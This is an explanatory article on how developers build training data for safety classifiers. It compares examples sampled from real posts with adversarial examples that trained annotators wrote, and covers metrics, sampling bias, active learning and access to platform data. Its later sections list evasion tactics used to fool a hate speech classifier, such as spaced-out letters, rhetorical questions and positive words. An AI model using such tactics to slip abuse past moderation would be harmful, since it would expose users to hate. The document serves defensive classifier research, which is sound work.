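# Adversarial training data for AI safety: examples written by annotators and examples sampled from real content

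## The two sources and the terms needed to compare them

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless, usually by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts to remove abuse or send it to a human moderator. Chatbot developers run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy, but common categories are hate speech, threats and encouragement of self-harm.

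Most of these programs learn from examples. The developer collects thousands of texts, people label each one as safe or unsafe under the policy, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe texts have in common and how they differ from the safe ones (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It can therefore also learn accidental patterns in the examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an OpenAI moderation classifier that sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hate, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful.

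Newer language models can classify text by reading the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a written policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Labelled examples still matter, because OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The company also uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to review.

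A classifier learns little from text it already handles correctly. When it gets a text wrong, the rule it has learned differs from the policy, and retraining on that text with the right label may correct the difference. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) argue in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that some people go to great lengths to avoid detection, so developers should expect them to look for a classifier's weak points and should look for those points first.

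Classifiers also flag harmless text by mistake. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier gave the words "black women" a high hate score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier for chatbots, notes that a filter that catches harmful prompts may be too restrictive to use if it also blocks many harmless ones. Developers therefore look for harmless text that resembles abuse as well as abuse that looks harmless.

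### A post found online and a sentence composed for the purpose

Sampled data is text that someone wrote for their own reasons, and that a researcher later selected and an annotator labeled. An annotator is a person who produces or judges data for a dataset. For example, a developer who wants a classifier that detects insults could copy posts from a cooking forum, such as this invented one: "Only an idiot puts cream in carbonara." The person who posted it wanted to win an argument about pasta, and an annotator later marked it as an insult.

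The developer could instead ask an annotator to write an insult that the current classifier will let through. She might write, "Your cooking is so memorable that the smoke alarm knows it by heart." This contains no rude words, and "memorable" is usually praise. Written data is text that human annotators compose for a dataset. An example's writer is the annotator who composes it, and its labeller is the annotator who judges whether it is harmful. One person can do both jobs.

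Once the two sentences are in a file with the label "insult", a reader can't tell how they got there. The carbonara post may have come from a random sample of everything on the forum, or from a search for the word "idiot", in which case the file will contain many posts with that word and few insults like the smoke alarm sentence. The smoke alarm sentence depends on who the writer was, what instructions she had and whether she could see the classifier's output while she worked. Documentation often gives little detail on these points. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found a full description of the people who had produced the content in only four, all of which consisted of examples written for the dataset. Researchers who sample posts mostly don't know who wrote them.

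Who labels the examples is a separate choice. In the same review, experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the datasets, crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) labelled 21, a mix of the two labelled seven, and professional moderators labelled three. Those described as experts ranged from undergraduates with modest training to researchers with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. A labeller of sampled data has to work out what a stranger meant, often without seeing the rest of the conversation. A writer knows what she meant, so she can label her own text, though other people may read it differently. Language models can also supply labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains its classifier on an existing collection of prompts, using GPT-4.1 to label the type of harm in each unsafe one.

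Prevalence is the share of harmful items in a body of text, and dataset builders can largely choose it for their own datasets. It averaged 36.7% across the 63 datasets, while Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that the prevalence of abuse in ordinary online text is probably below 1%. Builders who sample real content can raise prevalence by labelling only posts that contain known hate words, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out. Builders who commission written examples can ask for more harmful ones. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 41,255 entries written by trained annotators, of which 54% are hateful.

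*Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains on 13,000 harmful prompts from a collection in which people deliberately attacked a chatbot, and 13,000 harmless prompts from a set of everyday requests. This even split gives a classifier many examples of both kinds. But the two halves come from different sources and presumably differ in style as well as in harm, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

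### Two words with two meanings each

The meaning of "synthetic" has changed within a few years. In hate speech papers from about 2020, it meant that people had made the text up. Vidgen and Derczynski use it for datasets composed by experts or by children acting out a bullying scenario. Vidgen and colleagues call their own annotators' entries synthetic, including those modelled closely on real posts, because the annotators substantially altered each post. In current work, the word usually means that a language model produced the text. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, prompts language models with invented personas and calls the output synthetic hate speech. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also applies the term to labels, so a real post labelled by a machine has a synthetic label.

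Markov and colleagues, writing between the two periods, use "synthetic" for both hand-crafted and model-generated text, so readers need to check which kind was used when a study reports that "synthetic data" helped or hurt a classifier. "Machine-written data" is a plainer name for text that a language model generates for a dataset, and it leaves "written data" for text that people write. A few cases are borderline. For example, Markov and colleagues filled the gap in sentence frames such as "… is selfish" with names of groups or objects. A program may well have assembled those sentences, but people devised the frames, so the sentences count as written data.

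"Adversarial" is harder to define because both of its meanings are in use. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial examples", concedes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no standard definition. He prefers to define them by intent, as inputs that an attacker designed to make a model err, whether or not the model does. He notes that if only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and would measure nothing.

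Data collectors often call an example "adversarial" because the model got it wrong, not because someone meant it to fool the model. When Dinan and colleagues collected "adversarial" messages, they counted a message only if the worker thought it offensive and the classifier marked it safe. Their "standard" messages came from workers who wrote offensive text with no classifier to beat. As Goodfellow's argument predicts, the original classifier scored zero on the adversarial test set. Because the messages were chosen for fooling that classifier, its score doesn't measure how good it was, and only other models' scores on the set are informative. *Learning from the Worst* shows how much the two meanings can differ. Its annotators tried to trick a classifier, and 54.7% of their entries did so in the first round of collection but only 27.7% in the last. All the entries in the last round are adversarial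 by intent, but only about a quarter are adversarial by error.

The second meaning is more useful for training data, with the selection made explicit: an adversarial example is one that somebody chose or wrote because a given model gets it wrong. Whether a text is adversarial therefore depends on the model. Once a developer has retrained the classifier on the smoke alarm sentence, the sentence may stop being adversarial. An example's source doesn't determine whether it is adversarial either. The standard messages of Dinan and colleagues are written data but not adversarial, while a real forum post that a developer picks because the classifier missed it is both sampled and adversarial.

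### How to score a classifier and its labellers

Take an invented test set of 1,000 texts. Labellers have marked 100 of them as harmful, and a classifier has flagged 120.

| | Labellers: harmful | Labellers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier passes it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and it falls towards zero if either one does. Accuracy is a poor measure by comparison, because a program that flagged nothing would be right on 900 of the 1,000 texts, only 40 fewer than this classifier.

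These figures treat harmful text as the class of interest. The F1 for the harmless class in this table is 0.97. "Macro" F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.85, and "weighted" F1 weights each class by its size, which gives 0.94. The same classifier on the same texts can therefore have an F1 of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.94, depending on the convention. Dinan and colleagues prefer the F1 of the offensive class for this reason. One of their simple models had a weighted F1 of 94.8% on a set of Wikipedia comments, but an offensive-class F1 of 71.4%.

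Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, so the same classifier can score very differently on datasets that contain different proportions of harmful text. If the classifier still catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 40 in every 900 harmless ones, but runs on 100,000 texts of which 1% are harmful, it catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful texts and wrongly flags 4,400 others. Recall is still 0.80, but precision falls to 0.15 and F1 to 0.26. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that on a dataset that is 70% hate speech, a program that flags every text regardless of content has 70% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.82.

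All of this assumes a fixed threshold. Average precision instead looks at the whole ranking, from the text with the highest score to the one with the lowest. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, the reference page for a function in a widely used software library, gives the formula

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. In its small example, four texts have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1, and the first and third are harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, precision is 1 and recall rises from 0 to 0.5. Lowering it to 0.4 lets in a harmless text and adds no recall, so that step contributes nothing. At 0.35 precision is 2/3 and recall reaches 1. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83.

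*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses average precision because it suits data in which one class is much larger than the other. But average precision still depends on prevalence. Random scores would give an average precision of about 0.1 on the thousand texts in the table and about 0.01 on the stream with 1% harm.

All of these numbers are computed as if the labellers' verdicts were correct, so it helps to know how much labellers agree with one another. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

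Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score a lot. In one of his examples, two people sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 judgements, 14 are 0, so two values drawn at random from those 20 would differ about 44% of the time. The pair differ on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or roughly 0.095, which is barely better than chance. Tonneau and colleagues had labellers repeat a practice exercise until alpha reached 0.7, then gave every tweet to three of them and used the majority label. A high alpha shows that labellers apply the guidelines in the same way, but they can still all miss the same things, for instance if none of them knows the slang of the group that a post attacks.

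### Why developers have to choose

Neither source supplies everything a developer needs. Writers can produce harmful text on demand and in the variety requested, and Vidgen and Derczynski acknowledge that written data may cover more types of abuse than a sample does. They also call written data "inherently non-authentic". A paid writer is not insulting anyone out of anger, and may use constructions that people on a real forum would not. Vidgen and colleagues found that some of their annotators had produced unrealistic entries while trying to include the devices they were assigned.

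Real text sampled from one source may not represent another. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets, whose texts are usually short and often come from Twitter or Wikipedia, did badly on the much longer prompts that OpenAI's customers send. They needed examples from that traffic to match it, but harmful examples are rare in random samples. Hate made up an average of 0.7% of posts in the Twitter samples that Tonneau and colleagues labelled. Among the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, labellers would have to read about 2.5 million randomly drawn prompts to find 1,000 that involve self-harm, and nearly six million to find 1,000 that involve hateful threats.

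## How to sample real content when harmful posts are rare

### Random and boosted random samples

The simplest way to build a dataset from real content is to draw posts at random and have people label them all. Apart from chance differences, the sample has the same mix of topics, authors and kinds of abuse as the platform, so a developer can also use it to estimate how a classifier will perform there. But the sample contains little harmful text. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) cites estimates of the prevalence of abuse from 0.001% to 8%, depending on the platform.

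Boosted random sampling starts from a random sample and adds posts from places where abuse is more common. One widely used collection of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, combines a random sample with comments by users blocked for personal attacks. In the version distributed by the competition site Kaggle, 9.6% of the 312,737 comments are abusive.

The random part of such a collection still reflects the site it came from. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted about 160,000 of the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven of the topics concerned the running of Wikipedia, such as citations, deletions and page layout. These topics covered 54% of all the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones, so a classifier trained on the collection learns what harmless text looks like largely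 from talk about editing. When the researchers removed the comments on these topics, the classifier did as well as before on Wikipedia and better on tweets, where it correctly classified more of both the toxic and the harmless ones. A topic model needs no labels, so a builder can run it first and avoid paying people to label comments that are of little use on other sites.

### Searches by word, topic or account

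In focused sampling, the builder searches for words, topics or accounts that tend to come with abuse and labels the results, without using a random sample as a base. This is the usual way to build a hate speech dataset. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted 73 datasets built by searching for keywords or hashtags, and 26 built by looking at particular targets or platforms where the builders expected hate. Many builders combined methods.

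A keyword search needs a good list of keywords, and for many languages none exists. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection covering several African languages, found few hateful tweets in Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin in a trial round. It used hateful, abusive or controversial words that native speakers supplied, and also collected tweets from public figures who often posted abuse. For Tigrinya, *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) describes a search that starts from a few seed words and widens through a vector space, in which similar items lie close together. This was meant to avoid the limited variety of a fixed list.

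Even a long keyword list misses abuse that uses none of its words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites a tweet that mocks Republicans for achieving nothing while they control all three branches of government. The tweet contains no hate word, but the researchers class it as hateful under their broad definition. Lists can also match harmless posts, such as a joke about a musician in the "white trash rap/rock genre". Labellers can throw out the harmless matches, but they never see the hateful posts that the search missed.

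The posts that a search does find may also share features that have nothing to do with abuse, and a classifier can learn those instead. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for this problem in six English datasets. They reduced each dataset's categories to abusive and not abusive, and trained the same simple classifier on each dataset. They tested it by cross-validation, training on nine tenths of a dataset and testing on the remaining tenth until every tenth had served as the test. They also counted the explicitly abusive posts, defined as those containing at least one word from a list of abusive words. Implicit abuse works through sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes.

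| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Sampling | Abusive posts that are explicit | Macro F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | Focused | 51.3% | 71.8 |
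| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | Focused | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | Focused | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Implicit abuse should be harder to detect because no single word identifies it, and the scores do mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is the Waseem data, on which the classifier scored 80.5 even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain a listed word. This dataset was by far the most frequently used in the field at the time, so a good deal of published work depended on it.

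The high score came largely from the search. Waseem's search terms were chosen as likely to occur alongside abuse, and they brought in many tweets about women in sport, especially about whether women should commentate on football. Many of those tweets were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated. The four words most closely tied to abuse in the Waseem data are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", whereas the top ten in the Founta data are all swear words, slurs or insults.

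To see what effect this has, the researchers took a classifier trained on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers then read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the 350 or so flagged tweets were harmless.

They also retrained the classifier after deleting words from the dataset. Without 25 topic words such as "football" and "announcer", its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Without the 17 search terms the dataset's builders had used, it fell to 76.3. The six-point drop may be milder than the result on sports tweets because the researchers picked the 25 words from only the top 100, and the test tweets came from the same search as the training tweets, so any remaining bias still helped the classifier.

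Most of that benefit disappears when the classifier is tested on a different dataset. The classifier trained on the Waseem data scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five datasets. On the Kaggle comments it scored 61.2, where a program that flagged nothing would score about 47. The classifiers trained on the Kaggle and Founta data scored 85.8 and 84.7 on each other's datasets, close to their scores on their own. Other focused samples had similar faults. In the Warner data, almost 80% of the mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was one of the most predictive words because of a stereotype about who controls the American media.

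The Waseem data also has little variety in its authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. (*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites another analysis that puts the racist account's share at 96%.) This is probably because the dataset's builders looked for people who often used their search terms. A classifier can therefore do well on this data by recognising one person's style or favourite subjects. Two earlier systems used the author's identity as an input, and their developers reported good results but tested them only on this dataset.

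Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. To reduce topic bias, they suggest adding randomly drawn posts that contain words the dataset misleadingly links to abuse, such as "football". Most random tweets about football are harmless, so adding them weakens that link. Dataset builders have to find these words first, though, and the researchers warn that the Waseem data contains more of them than the few they propose to correct.

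### Sampling method or source?

In the comparison of six datasets, the boosted random samples and the focused samples mostly came from different sites, so the sites could account for some of the difference in scores. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both methods to the same text. They used the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments and a larger collection of 1.8 million posts from the platform Civil Comments. From each they drew random samples of 20,000 posts, which count as boosted because the Wikipedia collection was already boosted and the Civil Comments collection probably was too. They also drew samples of the same size by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism".

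Focused samples were again harder to classify. On the Wikipedia comments, the F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9. The gap between sources was larger, at 32 points for the boosted random samples, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text affects the results more than the sampling method does. Switching to topic sampling lowered macro F1, the measure that Wiegand and colleagues used, by about 7 points on Wikipedia and 3 on Civil Comments, compared with an 18-point difference between Wiegand and colleagues' best and worst datasets.

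Their study can't separate the effect of the source from that of the labels, because the two collections also defined abuse differently. The choice of topic mattered too. When they searched Civil Comments for only the word "Trump", 13.6% of the posts were abusive, compared with 9.3% for the wider list, and the F1 rose to 38.9. They tested each classifier only on posts sampled the same way as its training data, so the experiment can't show how a classifier trained on a focused sample performs on ordinary posts. The result on sports tweets remains the best evidence on that question. A builder who can choose a source should first consider whether it resembles the place where the classifier will run, then how to search it.

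### Ranking posts with several classifiers

Researchers who test search engines also have to find rare items in large collections. To measure how many relevant documents an engine finds, they need to know which documents are relevant, but nobody can read them all. Since the early 1990s they have usually used pooling, in which several different systems rank the collection and people judge only the documents that at least one system ranks highly.

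*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* uses classifiers to select tweets for labelling. The researchers began with a large random sample of tweets, collected without keywords. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets and scored every tweet with each resulting model. A tweet entered the pool if any model's score passed a threshold, and the researchers then drew about 5,000 tweets from the pool at random for labelling. They had found that taking only the highest-scoring tweets gave less variety. Lowering the threshold lets in more tweets that are unusual, but also more that are harmless.

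Hate made up 14.1% of the labelled tweets. To measure variety, the researchers divided the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word by the number with one. A dataset built only by searching for those words would score zero. The pooled dataset scored 14.6%, so about one in eight of its hateful tweets contained no listed word. The Founta data, which combined random sampling with keywords, scored 10.4%. The pooled tweets were also far less concentrated among a few users than those in the Waseem data, with only seven of 9,534 users contributing more than two tweets.

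Pooling still depends on earlier datasets. At least four of the five datasets used to train the models came from keyword searches, so the models were probably better at finding hate that contains such keywords. New classifiers trained on the pooled data had the same weakness. The best one caught 55% of the hateful test tweets that contained a hate word but only 27% of those without one. The exact 27% figure is unreliable because it represents only four of 15 tweets. The study also does not show how much hate stayed outside the pool, since measuring that would require labelling a large random sample of the tweets that the models rejected.

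### Letting the current classifier choose what to label

Active learning needs only a few labelled examples to start, and no earlier datasets. A classifier trains on those examples and scores the unlabelled posts, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose which posts people label next. The classifier then retrains on the larger set, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

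Two common rules for sampling posts are to pick those a classifier scores closest to 0.5, known as uncertainty sampling, and to pick those it scores highest for harm. Posts near 0.5 should teach the classifier most about the boundary between harmful and harmless posts. But if harmful posts are rare, finding as many of them as possible may be more useful, and an early classifier makes so many mistakes that the posts it scores highest will include plenty of borderline cases anyway.

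The researchers tested this on the pooled dataset by hiding its labels and revealing each one only when the rule selected that tweet. They started with five hateful and five harmless tweets. Picking the tweets with the highest scores worked better than uncertainty sampling, especially when few tweets were labeled. After half the labels had been revealed, active learning had found about 80% of the hateful tweets, while random selection would have found about half. Pooling made the test easier by raising the prevalence of hateful tweets to 14% beforehand. But it also limited the classifier to the pooled tweets, and the researchers expect that it would have found more hateful tweets if it could have searched the whole random sample.

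*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, used the same approach outside a simulation. The researchers' first classifiers did badly on negative and neutral comments, of which they had few examples. The researchers ran their best model on 50,000 random comments from each news channel and sent annotators the 900 it most confidently labelled negative or neutral. Adding these comments to the training data improved the classifier, mainly on the neutral class.

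Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI combined three sampling rules in 2022 to collect training examples from its customers' traffic. OpenAI first drew a large random sample of the traffic, masked information that could identify people, and scored every text with its latest moderation classifier. It then selected texts in three ways in parallel. It chose some at random from the whole sample, so that part of the training data would stay similar to the traffic. It chose others at random from the texts that scored above a threshold for some category of harm, and it also chose texts with scores near 0.5.

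Finally, the pipeline merged the three selections and used metadata to adjust the mix, weighting each group by the square root of its size. A group with 100 times as many texts as another received only ten times the weight, which kept the largest groups from crowding out the rest. OpenAI also changed the balance among the three selections over time, depending on which categories it most wanted to improve.

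OpenAI compared the pipeline with random sampling, starting both with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from the traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts that the pipeline selected were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The share of hateful threats was 22 times higher with the pipeline (0.67% compared with 0.03%), and that of self-harm was about 21 times higher (1.85% compared with 0.09%). OpenAI's estimates of prevalence vary, since the same paper gives 0.017% for hateful threats and 0.04% for self-harm in sampled user prompts, roughly half the random rates here.

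Even after the 22-fold gain, hateful threats made up only 0.67% of the sample, or about 13 in a round of 2,000 labels, and OpenAI also used language models to generate examples for the rarest categories. In a separate experiment, OpenAI measured the value of real traffic by training one classifier on about 159,000 public and purpose-made examples and another on the same examples plus 60,000 labelled texts from its traffic. On a test set from that traffic, the additional texts raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm and from 0.57 to 0.85 for hateful threats. These figures come from a small classifier of the GPT-3 period, and a current model that already applies the policy more accurately before training might gain less.

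### What the classifier's own scores can hide

Apart from its random sample, OpenAI's pipeline selects examples using the current classifier's scores. If the classifier gives a confident low score to a kind of abuse missing from its training data, neither a high-score rule nor uncertainty sampling will select it. The first examples therefore matter a lot, and builders usually find them by keyword. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, note that this can bias the starting set in ways that are hard to foresee. Someone looking for news about contraception might search for "birth control", which seems precise, and get articles heavily skewed towards Catholic views.

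They tested how well active learning recovers from such a start, using a collection of social media comments in which 1.34% were hate speech against religious groups. In the biased condition, all 50 hateful examples in the starting set were about Muslims, so examples of hate against other religions could only be added during the ten rounds of active learning, each with 100 labels. They repeated each experiment 25 times and measured how much of the hate against those other groups the final classifier caught.

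The classifier caught 2% with uncertainty sampling, 17% with random sampling and 55% with discriminative active learning, the best method. Discriminative active learning trains a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts that look least like those already labelled. It doesn't use the first classifier's harm scores. It selected 101 hateful comments on average, 94 of them about the groups missing from the start. Uncertainty sampling selected 69, of which only 39% were about those groups.

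The biased start explains only part of the failure. When the starting examples covered all the religions, the classifier trained with uncertainty sampling still caught only 5% of the hateful comments. On a collection of news articles, where the classifier had to learn that sports stories also belonged to the target class, every active learning method found between 86% and 91% of them. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the news topics were easy enough for a few labelled articles to correct the classifier, but two collections aren't enough to establish the reason. No method was close to usable on the hate speech task, where precision stayed below 0.2, meaning that more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms.

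The study still gives developers reason to check more than the overall F1. From the biased start, a variant of discriminative active learning had the highest F1, at 0.18. The original method scored 0.16 and random sampling 0.13, and neither was significantly worse than the variant, but the original method caught three times as much of the missing hate as random sampling did. Developers can also deliberately spread the starting examples across groups. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) starts active learning on TikTok comments with 30 examples, five for each political party. This helps only with groups the developers have thought of. Continued random sampling, as in OpenAI's pipeline, can find the others, but slowly.

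### Privacy, deleted posts and access to platforms

People who post on a forum or type to a chatbot may not want a stranger to label their words or a company to train on them. OpenAI masked personal information before it selected texts, but someone who describes a crisis at home may still be recognisable to people who know them. Markov and colleagues couldn't release their test set of customer traffic, for privacy and legal reasons, and compared their classifier with a competitor's on public data instead. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the classifier worked on the traffic it was built for.

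Protecting authors' privacy can conflict with checking a dataset. Wiegand and colleagues discovered that tweets in the Waseem data were concentrated in a few accounts because they could see which account had written each one, and they printed the account names in their paper. Removing all author information would make that check impossible. Replacing each name with an arbitrary code would preserve the number of posts per author, but anyone who can search the platform may still find the author of a public post by its wording.

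Real posts also disappear. Steimel, Dakota and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual Abusive Language Detection*, could still obtain 15,715 of the 16,000 tweets in an English hate speech dataset. The loss was small, under 2%, but it may not be random. Platforms remove posts that break their rules, and people delete posts they regret, so the missing posts are probably more harmful than the rest. A new sample has the same problem if the builder collects it after moderators have removed posts.

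Researchers outside social media companies now have more trouble getting posts. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its programming interface in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the next year. Many of the datasets in this section consist of tweets and would be harder to build today.

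In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now offers another route. It requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that explains the article's two parts. Article 40(12) covers public data, which researchers request from the platform itself. Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, and a national regulator, in most cases the Irish one, decides on requests. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says on its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

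Researchers have been able to request non-public data since 29 October 2025, as the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) explains. By the time of Weller's talk in September 2026, regulators had approved no applications. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and meet strict security standards. They must also apply separately for each platform. Requests for public data have had mixed results, because platforms disagree about what counts as public and don't always respond.

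Article 40 is for research on systemic risks, which Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act* as including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or public health. An academic who needs a sample of hate speech to study how it spreads could therefore qualify, but a company that wants examples for its own classifier could not. If regulators begin to approve requests, researchers might gain access to the platforms' own records of content they have flagged, which Weller gives as an example of non-public data. Article 40 may also apply beyond social media, since in August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines.

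## How trained annotators write examples that a classifier gets wrong

When developers use a classifier's own scores to choose which posts people label, they rarely find abuse that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. A writer can look for such abuse directly by composing a sentence, seeing immediately how the classifier scores it, and rewriting it until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call a classifier used this way a "model in the loop".

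Vidgen and colleagues used this method to create the 41,255 entries in *Learning from the Worst*. They trained and supervised twenty annotators, who wrote the entries in four rounds of about 10,000. Each round ended with retraining the classifier on the new entries, so in the next round the annotators faced a classifier that had learned from their earlier ones. The researchers also changed the instructions between rounds, partly because of problems in the entries from the previous round.

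The writers used a definition of hate as abuse that targets people because of a group characteristic, such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Abuse of men, white people or heterosexuals didn't count as hate. The writers focused on a list of 29 identities. From the second round on, they also recorded the target of each hateful entry and labelled the entry as one of five types: derogation (open insults), animosity (implicit or subtle abuse), threats, dehumanisation, and support for hateful people, groups or events.

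### Free invention

The first model in the loop was RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model that the researchers had trained on 11 public English datasets. These held 468,928 entries, 22% of them hateful or toxic. The writers received no tactics for the first round, so they relied on their own ideas and on any weaknesses they noticed in the model's responses.

The model misclassified 54.7% of the 11,157 entries, even though many of the writers were still learning the job. It missed 49.2% of the hateful entries and wrongly flagged 64.6% of the harmless ones.

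A second annotator checked each entry. Two experts in online hate oversaw the project, and expert annotators reviewed the 1,011 entries that a checker had marked as wrong. They removed 385 and settled the label or adjusted the wording of the rest. Adversarial writing needs this check more than ordinary labelling does. If a writer mislabels a sentence that the model classifies correctly, the disagreement makes it look as though the sentence fooled the model. Without a check, the entries that seem to fool the model would include many of these mistakes, and the next model would learn from them.

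### Assigned strategies and contrast pairs

For the second round, the researchers took known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers from earlier studies and turned them into strategies for the writers, called pivots. Ten were for hateful entries. A writer might phrase an attack as a rhetorical question, open with something neutral and undermine it in the next clause, or put spaces between the letters of an offensive word. Other pivots were to use rare insults or positive words such as "love", and one was to write statements with no trick.

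The other 12 pivots were for harmless entries that a classifier might mistake for hate. Some were for counter speech, in which someone quotes or mentions hate to reject it. Others were for swearing about a bad day, complaints about a public institution, insults aimed at one person for reasons unrelated to identity, or sentences that use "black" to describe the colour of a cat.

Half of the examples in the second round were edited copies. A contrast pair is an example and a minimally edited copy whose correct label is the opposite. For instance, the invented sentence "Immigrants are ruining this town" could be paired with "Potholes are ruining this town". A classifier that has learned to treat "ruining this town" as hateful will get the copy wrong, and training on both sentences teaches it that the phrase alone doesn't make a sentence hateful. Another possible copy, "Immigrants are rebuilding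 this town", keeps the group but changes what the speaker says about it, so the classifier can't rely on the word "immigrants" either.

The writers made these copies without seeing the model's predictions. They had to keep each copy realistic, make sure it clearly belonged to the opposite class, and vary the targets and the kinds of edit. Within those limits, they were to change as little as possible. Common edits included replacing a group with something like the local council, negating an attack, and quoting the hateful sentence to comment on it. Eighteen copies ended up with the same label as the original, an error the researchers noticed only after finishing the paper.

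In the second round, several writers also fell back on templates, repeating one sentence and changing only the group, as in "[group] are [bad quality]". In discussion sessions, they said they wanted to cover many identities, as the researchers had asked, and to fool the model as often as possible. The model doesn't change during a round, so a wording that fools it once will probably fool it again with another group in the same slot. The researchers banned templates, which give the next model little to learn from because near-identical sentences are easy to classify once the model has picked up the pattern.

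The other problem was that some writers produced unrealistic entries to fit their pivots. The researchers' example of a rare insult calls a group "sour misanthropes", a phrase that probably few people on a hateful forum would use. The researchers changed their guidance to stress realism, and in the next round they had the writers look at real hate.

### Entries modelled on real posts

In the third round, the writers searched the internet for hateful content to use as inspiration. They had to make at least one substantial change to what they found before showing it to the model. In the fourth round, each writer was also assigned a group, such as Muslims or women, and explored forums and communities where people attacked that group. There the writers looked for the subtlest hate they could find and for harmless text that would be hard to classify, such as neutral discussion of the group. In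 both rounds, half of the entries were again new and half were edited copies.

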